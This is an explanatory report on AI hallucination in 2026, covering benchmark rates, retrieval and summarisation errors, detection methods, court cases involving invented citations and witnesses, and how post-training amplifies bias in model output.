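In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Part of the rise from 51% may come from a change in the test questions.

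By contrast, hallucination rates for Anthropic's models rose for much of the year. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found rates of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 points more of the questions right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more of them wrong, so its index score stayed the same.

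Google's latest models are the clear exception. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, puts Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest of any model. But they answer fewer questions than Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the three best index scores, from 64 to 67, at different settings. The Gemini models therefore score at most 64, which at a 4% hallucination rate means their accuracy is no higher than about 66%. Out of 100 hard questions, Fable 5.2 would answer 79 correctly and 12 wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon would answer at most 66 correctly and fewer than 4 wrongly. For a tax adviser who can look up whatever the model leaves blank, Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better assistant.

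However, a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, ranks third on the same list, at 8%. Fable's scores also partly reflect another model's answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place, and the leaderboard lists Fable 5.2 with a similar fallback.

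### Whether reasoning training raises the rate

The models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, and most developers train this reasoning with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Such training can favour guessing, so it might increase hallucination.

Some early results suggest that training in reasoning can increase hallucination. OpenAI's April 2025 safety report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini used PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 hallucinated on 16% of them, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. In early 2025, the software company Vectara also found a difference in summarization, where the model is given the source text. DeepSeek-R1 added unsupported material to 14.3% of its summaries, compared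 with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but had less training in reasoning.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys controlled studies with conflicting results on how training models to reason affects hallucination. Yao and colleagues found that training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either step alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on worked examples. The survey concludes that evidence is growing that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that the effect of combining the two steps is in dispute.

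The 2026 scores make it unlikely that reasoning affects hallucination the same way in every model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both reason before answering, but Astra has a far lower hallucination rate. How training rewards or penalizes abstaining probably matters more than whether the model reasons, though the companies haven't published the comparisons that would test this.

Zhao and colleagues, also in the survey, found that letting a trained model think for longer did not reliably improve its factual accuracy. Raising Claude Fable 5.2's effort setting from high to maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79%, while its wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%. Longer thinking can help a model work out an answer or notice a contradiction, but it can't supply facts, such as dates, that the model never learned.

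### What can go wrong in retrieval

All the AA-Omniscience scores come from models answering from memory. Many professional tools instead use retrieval, fetching documents and adding them to the model's input. This supplies missing facts, but each step can introduce its own errors.

Suppose a property manager asks an assistant how much notice the company must give to end the lease on Unit 4. The files contain a 2019 lease, which requires three months' notice in clause 12, and a 2023 amendment that changes this to six.

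A typical search system cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It may return the wrong lease, such as the one for Unit 14, if the wording is almost identical. Often the model writes the search query itself, so it needs some knowledge of the field. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand an acronym to search for it efficiently, and that a badly calibrated model may not search when it should.

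The system selects only the best few results to pass to the model. The amendment reads "in clause 12, for 'three' substitute 'six'". It shares almost no words with the manager's question, so it may rank below a dozen less useful passages and never reach the model. The model will then answer "three months" and correctly cite a clause that is out of date.

A model can have the right passage and still misread it. If clause 12 sets one period for the landlord and another for the tenant, the model may give the landlord the tenant's period. It may also miss an exception two pages later.

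**Writing.** The manager also wants to know how to deliver the notice, which the retrieved passages don't cover. Many leases require registered post, so "by registered post" is a likely continuation, and the model may add it. Models guess the same way without retrieval, but here the invented sentence appears among sentences that came from the file.

**Citing.** Finally, the model may cite clause 12 for the sentence about registered post. The clause exists and the link opens, but the clause doesn't mention post. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang measured this in four early AI search engines. About a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence, and citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

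### Legal research tools

The best-known test of retrieval in professional work is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. In 2024 they put just over 200 questions to three commercial legal research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

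Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them, contrary to the vendors' claims. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately because it left most of them without a complete answer. AA-Omniscience measures hallucinations as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer accurately. By that measure, Lexis+ AI's rate would be about 49%, because it hallucinated on 17% of the questions and failed to answer 35% accurately.

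Many of the errors matched the steps above. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, though the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case was real and fairly described, but the tool had missed the later decision, as the assistant in the lease example missed the amendment.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave a hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for legal research systems with retrieval. Those figures are best treated as historical, because the products date from 2024 and the models available to their makers have improved a great deal since.

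A newer legal test, run by Artificial Analysis, factors hallucination into the score. Its questions come from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. Agents carry out 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, and a panel of three judges marks each piece of work against a list of criteria and checks it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to how a partner would treat a memo with an invented clause, although an agent that hallucinates still scores no lower than one that submits nothing.

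### News and medical questions

The largest test on news comes from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of the answers. Voronoi, a data graphics site, summarised this as assistants misrepresenting news in 45% of cases, but the figure includes sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution. These were the most common kind and affected 31% of answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, and this figure is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news itself badly wrong.

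In the SourceCheckup study, Wu and colleagues (2025) split models' medical answers into single statements and checked each statement against the page the model had cited for it. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Models and search tools have changed since then, but it is still useful to distinguish the rate per statement from the rate per answer, because a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one unsupported statement even if the rate per statement stays the same.

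### Summaries of a file

When a model summarises a document, the facts are already in its input, so errors cannot come from searching for or selecting documents. They can still occur when the model decides what to keep, shortens it and, in many offices, fits it to a template.

Models may invent details to fill in a template. If a clinic's note has a heading for the physical examination but the doctor never listened to the patient's chest, a model may write "chest clear" because those words usually follow the heading. Models can also overgeneralise when they summarise. "The drug reduced pain in this group of older women" can become "the drug reduces pain", which is a broader claim than the study made. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts with the originals and often found this error. For three of the ten models they tested, between 26% and 73% of the summaries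 overgeneralised. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for clinical notes. In their study, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that a model had written from consultation transcripts and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate was 3.45%.

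A rate of 1.47% sounds low next to the others in this section, but a note has many sentences. If errors fell independently, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share of affected notes should be lower than this, but still many times the rate per sentence.

Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because nothing on the page looks wrong. Current models still make them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in only 31% of its attempts. A missing point or a wrong sum also counts as a failure, so the other 69% is not a hallucination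 rate. But the result does show that a model can give an incomplete or wrong answer even when the document is in its input.

### Transcripts of speech

Many clinical notes and meeting summaries start from a recording, which a speech recognition program first converts into text. Modern programs do this partly by predicting likely words, as a language model does. They can transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" or assign a sentence to the wrong speaker. During a pause, when the recording contains little sound, they may also insert words that nobody said.

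*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper invents text when transcribing speech. The study used thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio, and recordings with more silence produced more of them. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false claim about a person. They tested the 2023 version of Whisper, so the rate may not hold for current products.

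An error in the transcript passes into the summary because the summarising model has only the text. If the transcript mistakenly contains "fifty milligrams", a summary that repeats the figure matches the transcript but misreports the consultation. A checker who compares the summary with the transcript will not find the error.

### Detecting hallucinations automatically

One family of methods asks the model the same question several times, as the consistency check in the previous section did. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a finer version, called semantic entropy. They collected about ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

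H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If a model gives ten different birthdays, H is ln 10, or about 2.3. Across a range of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Like the simpler check, this misses errors the model repeats. After that check, GPT-5 still got 14% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and on those it had given the same wrong answer twice. Retrieval makes this problem worse, because a model that reads the outdated lease ten times will probably write "three months" ten times.

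Hallucinations can also be detected from the model's internal activity. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used web searches to label names, dates and citations in models' answers as real or invented. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each label from the model's activity at those words. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe gave an invented item a higher score than a real one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. The probe also works while the model is writing and needs only one answer.

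That result does not necessarily conflict with Kazei's case, where a search of one small model found no single feature for invention. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals, and the Llama model is far larger. Only someone with access to a model's internals can use a probe, so customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini cannot use one unless the company offers it. A probe also measures the model's internal state, so it may miss a false statement that the model learned as fact or copied correctly from the wrong document.

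Citation checking ignores the model and examines the output. How hard it is depends on the error. UNC Law Library lists four kinds of false citation that the legal database Lexis plans to label:

- a fictional citation
- a fictional case name with the citation of a real but unrelated case
- a fictional quotation from a real case
- a fictional holding, meaning a decision on a point of law, attributed to a real case

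A program can catch an invented case with a nonexistent citation by looking up the citation. If the invented case has a real case's citation, the program must also compare the case names. Lexis and Westlaw have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one that shared its citation. The lookup can also fail if the database contains invented cases. In 2023, both platforms briefly held the full text of one that a judge had attached to an opinion. Searching the judgment's text will catch most false quotations.

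Fictional holdings are harder to catch because the case, the citation and any quotation may all be genuine. A program has to judge whether the text supports the claim, which is usually done with another language model. In Wu and colleagues' study, the automatic checker agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether a source supported a statement. At that rate, a doctor would disagree with about six of the checker's verdicts in a report with 50 cited claims.

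A support check also covers only the sources the answer cites. In the lease example, it would compare "three months" with clause 12 of the 2019 lease and find a match. Finding the 2023 amendment would require a new search.

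## Invented material in court filings, reports and records

Most professional work stays in private files, so few people outside the office learn when a model has made something up in it. Court filings are an exception because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case a lawyer cites, the judge can do the same, and the judge's decision is usually public. The law therefore has the best records of hallucinations in finished documents.

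### Charlotin's database

*AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting them in April 2025. An accusation from the other side is not enough for a case to be listed, but he includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged and never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

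He sorts the errors into four classes: fabrications, false quotations from real sources, misrepresentations of real material, and outdated material, such as overturned rulings.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, decided in June 2023. The claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on a fake opinion.

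Fabrication is the most common error in Charlotin's table. A snapshot from early 2026 shows 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January. Of these, 47 involved something fabricated, 17 a misrepresentation, 10 a false quotation and 2 an overturned ruling (one decision can involve several). Errors involving a real case are harder to spot, as Charlotin told Michigan Public (2025), so models do not necessarily fabricate more often than they misrepresent.

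Charlotin's list has grown fast, from 116 cases in May 2025, according to a Willison (2025) post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, to 206 in July, according to NPR (2025). Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 by mid-December 2025. It reached 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 23 November, when Amanda Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin for the ABA Journal in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, it was 2,334.

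Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in the database's own download on 12 October. Lawyers were involved in 4 entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to that date. Vaquill has a commercial interest in the subject, but its total of 225 for 2023 to 2025 is close to an independent count. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's count of 239 US cases involving lawyers. Some of the increase in 2025 is probably because Charlotin started looking for cases that year.

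### What the count cannot show

The quarterly totals have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

He may be right, but the latest figures are incomplete because he adds decisions as he finds them. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November but then held only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise further. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they criticise, so the effect of a better model would show up late. Not every newer model has been better. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* found that GPT-5.1 did significantly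 worse than earlier versions, inventing 6.57% of its legal citations.

The count also doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The 2,334 cases could be a tiny share of those filings or a worrying one. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", but in 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were many more than he had listed. Both can be true, since a false citation enters the database only if someone notices it and a court then writes about it. Better detection would raise the count even if filings stayed the same, and Charlotin sells an automated checker.

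Another weakness is that courts often don't establish where an error came from. For 44 of the 50 January decisions, the column for the AI tool contains only "Implied". Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska ruling of 4 December 2026 about two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain how the cases got there. The Nebraska Supreme Court did not settle the question, but a different database, run by the company Axis Intelligence, listed generative AI as responsible.

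Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require US courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. Those reports would include decisions that Charlotin misses, but not filings that nobody questions.

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

The New Mexico case *State v. Sandoval* involved invented evidence as well as misstated law. Oscar Sandoval had been sentenced to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children, and Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer, took on his appeal. Scarcella (2026) reported in the Reuters article *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and expected "a bulletproof summary" of the trial.

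Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes the court's order against a lawyer whose brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three real people. In one passage a man said the defendant had threatened him, and in another a witness described the gunman's clothes. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

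In August 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered Aarons to explain the material, including "fictional statements" that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. He admitted that he had not checked the facts or the law before signing. He had also not told Sandoval about the errors or the proceedings against himself.

On 9 September the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings end. It also gave Sandoval's appeal to a public defender, who has to start again because the court struck out everything already filed.

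A citation checker could not have detected the four invented witnesses, because no public database lists who testified at a trial in Las Cruces. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find them. Aarons had case materials and could have searched them for the names in a few minutes.

### False citations from both sides

Courts rely on each side to check the other, but that failed in June 2026 in a federal case in Mississippi, where a lawyer was suing a municipality over fees. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reported that the judge reviewed briefs from both parties with errors created by AI, which she called an "unusual scenario". 星島日報 (2026), the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, reported that lawyers on both sides had cited cases that do not exist.

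The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, cancelled the trial and imposed fines. Both clients then had to find new lawyers, however strong their claims were. An opposing lawyer who relies on the same kind of tool without checking its output gives the court much less protection against invented cases than one who looks up each case.

### *Fletcher v. Experian*

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that contained hallucinated material in a case against the credit bureau Experian. When she had to account for the material, she named the legal research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine which source had produced the errors.

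The court wrote that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". Other courts have reasoned the same way. In June the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty had they disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

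In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer's filings contained 23 fake citations, many of them submitted after he knew about the problem. The court fined him $5,000 for them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports his defence that 90% of his citations were accurate. If that was right, he had cited about 230 authorities, and his opponent still had to look up all of them to find the 23 fakes.

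Courts do not always sanction lawyers for hallucinated citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit in which a dissenting judge found an "astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations. The dissenter wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Invented material has also reached court orders, which is more serious because an order binds people. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a federal judge's temporary block on a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the judge's orders included invented parties, invented quotations and a case that does not exist. The appeals court gave the lawsuit to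 another judge. It called the orders "sloppy edicts", according to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*.

A murder case in Georgia shows how invented material can pass from a lawyer to a judge. At a hearing in the state's Supreme Court, the chief justice identified at least five nonexistent cases cited in a trial court's order denying the defendant a new trial. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for, and three quotations were invented. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), the material apparently came from a draft the prosecutor wrote for the judge to sign. US judges often ask the winning side for such a draft. Once signed, the draft carries the court's authority, so later readers have less reason to doubt it.

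### Who files such papers

Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer. In Vaquill's count, 885 of 1,492 US entries involved someone representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer and don't have a subscription to a legal database.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, by Riana Pfefferkorn for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, identified the firms in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together making up 90%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The filings came from the claimant's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%.

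Many US lawyers practise alone or in small firms, so they would file many of the flawed briefs even if every firm had the same error rate. The analysis therefore does not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Comparing rates would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. There are still good reasons to expect a higher error rate in small firms, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft and may not pay for a full research service. In *Mata*, the lawyers said their subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases.

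Of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, 34 named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Some involved tools built for lawyers, including Westlaw products in six cases. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit responded that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. A firm that bans only ChatGPT would therefore fail to prevent some of these errors, as the error rates of legal tools in the previous section also suggest.

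Some people may not realise they are using a chatbot. In November 2026 two High Court judges in London criticised a senior Crown prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### What courts now require

Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, which predates language models, makes a lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion applying lawyers' professional duties to generative AI. The association said that managers must set clear policies on AI, and that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In December 2026, the Nebraska court said that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

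Some courts have added explicit rules. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI from every filer but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the sanctioned firm, for two years. It also told lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose where the error came from.

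A certificate adds little for lawyers who are already responsible for their filings, and anyone can sign one without reading the cases. Shay Elbaum's proposal, also described by Lawyer Ex Machina, would require filers to attach a copy of every unpublished case they cite. This is harder to do by habit because filers have to find the text, although a determined lawyer can attach a fake one, as happened in *Mata*.

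The penalties vary widely. Vaquill marks only 116 of its 587 US entries involving lawyers as having led to a professional sanction, and 158 of the 587 have a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. The largest, about $110,000, came in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

A lawyer can be sanctioned and still win. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers succeed despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits.

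### Consultancy, science, police and medical records

Other professions have no equivalent of Charlotin's database, but some individual cases are well documented.

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government reviewing a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues, according to the Associated Press. The corrected version removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and several nonexistent references, and it disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The government said the recommendations had not changed. Eight months later, Hale (2026) reported hallucinations in a KPMG report on AI.

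GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. In January 2026 it reported about 100 invented references in 51 of them, or roughly 1%. GPTZero sells software that finds such references, so it benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a listed paper exists. All 51 papers had passed review by other researchers in the field.

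In an English assault case, a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot to produce a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" version, to get the highest sentence. Even if every fact in the statement was right, its emotion came partly from that prompt. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A search of judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including this one, that were affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

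Invented material in medical records can affect a patient's treatment. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a man in London was invited to a diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool that summarises documents for doctors' practices had added the diagnosis to his record, along with suspected heart disease. The summary gave the hospital as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A staff member noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. The patient recognised the error because he knew his own medical history. If the tool had left out a real drug allergy, he might not have found out until someone gave him that drug.

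### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases the invented item was specific and fitted its surroundings, so reading the document again would not have exposed it. People could confirm the error only by comparing it with something outside the document, such as a trial record, a colleague's list of publications or the patient's own memory. In several cases the person who signed had access to that source too. (Why people skip such checks is a question for the section on human checking.)

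This also affects which errors become public. An opponent and a judge read a court brief, and outsiders read a government report. A care record may have no reader who was present at the original conversation, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how many false entries there are.

Removing invented cases or quotations from a filing often leaves in place the claims they were meant to support. The lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted their fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who, in November 2026, removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. A citation search would then find nothing wrong, because the false claims no longer had citations to check.

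In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Nadia Hicks (2026) describes a free service from her employer, the nonprofit Free Law Project, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. Like other citation lookups, it cannot check whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. It also cannot identify an argument that concedes too much, which takes a lawyer who knows the client. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, faults that could lose a case even if every citation passed the check.

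## How bias in text becomes stronger in a model's output

A language model can repeat an association from its training data at the same strength, or it can make the association stronger. Suppose 70% of the pronouns for nurses in a corpus are "she". A model that has learned this proportion gives "she" a probability of 70%. If the program running the model draws each word at random according to these probabilities, about 70% of the pronouns for nurses in its output will be "she", as in the corpus. If the program always picks the most likely word, all of them will be "she".

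Bias amplification is the difference between the two shares:

amplification = share in the output − share in the data

In the second case it is 100% − 70%, or 30 percentage points. Amplification is measured against the training data, which may misrepresent the world. If women made up 85% of nurses, a model that wrote "she" 85% of the time would match the workforce but still amplify the bias in its training data by 15 percentage points.

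### From photographs to text

The measurement goes back to programs that describe photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested a program trained to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84% in the program's descriptions of new pictures, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average amplification was 5.0 points over all activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the people in the training pictures. A second program, which labelled objects, amplified bias by 3.6 points on average. When a picture doesn't clearly show the sex of the person cooking, "woman" is usually the right guess, so a program trained for accuracy learns to guess it too often.

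The same comparison is harder for language models because most companies keep their training data private. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Then they had three versions of the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the male and female words in more than three million responses.

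Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in the corpus. The pretrained model's output contained even fewer women. On an index where 0 means an even split, occupations averaged 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the output. This is direct evidence that a language model can amplify bias, though it covers only one small model and one kind of bias.

### Who is missing from the corpus

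Some of the skew exists before training starts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that an active minority of users writes most of the web, and that people from rich Western countries are over-represented among them. Developers then filter the text for quality, which removes minority dialects. Filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources also tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

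*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open training corpora often both under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. One cause is that the makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, filtered it with a list of forbidden words that removed a disproportionate share of this language. A model trained on what remains probably learns more about these speakers from other people's descriptions than from their own writing.

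All of this happens before the corpus is complete, so it isn't amplification by the definition above. But the user sees the combined effect of bias in the corpus and amplification by the model. Women had a smaller share of most occupations in Dolma than in the US workforce, and the pretrained model reduced that share further.

### What pretraining adds

Thaler and colleagues found that a model amplified bias even when they drew words at random from its unmodified probabilities. This is surprising because pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, so pretraining alone should mostly reproduce the bias in the corpus.

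The measurement method may explain part of the gap. The corpus count includes every sentence that mentions a job, even those about particular people whose sex the writer knew. The model's responses describe an unnamed, typical member of the occupation. A model could reproduce both kinds of text accurately and still mention women less often in the second. Counting only corpus sentences that resemble the prompts would separate this effect from amplification by the model.

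### Raters who prefer the familiar

Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model assigned it a higher probability. The estimated weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 using those from another. Correctness scores don't capture everything a reader values, so some of the preference may be for clearer writing.

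A reward model trained on such ratings learns the preference, and reinforcement learning then acts on it. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. If several answers are equally good, the ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability towards answers that were already common. In the nurse example, if α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, so the probability of "she" rises from 70% to 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%. The raters added these 14 points of amplification by preferring the more usual sentence, not by preferring women as nurses.

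The same process also narrows output unrelated to social groups. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas in most of the rest. When they asked for several answers with their probabilities, the spread was close to that in a pretraining corpus. So the model had kept the wider range and could describe it, though its single answers hardly ever showed it.

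Raters are only one cause of narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two branches of Olmo 3, the newer open family, over 15 kinds of task in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished models kept 38% and 34% of the pretrained model's variety.

In the first step, before any preference training, the branch trained to reason imitated worked examples from just two other models and lost 62% of its variety. The other branch, which learned from a wider mix of sources, lost 38% in that step and another 23% in preference training. A third group, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on scored tasks, kept 93%.

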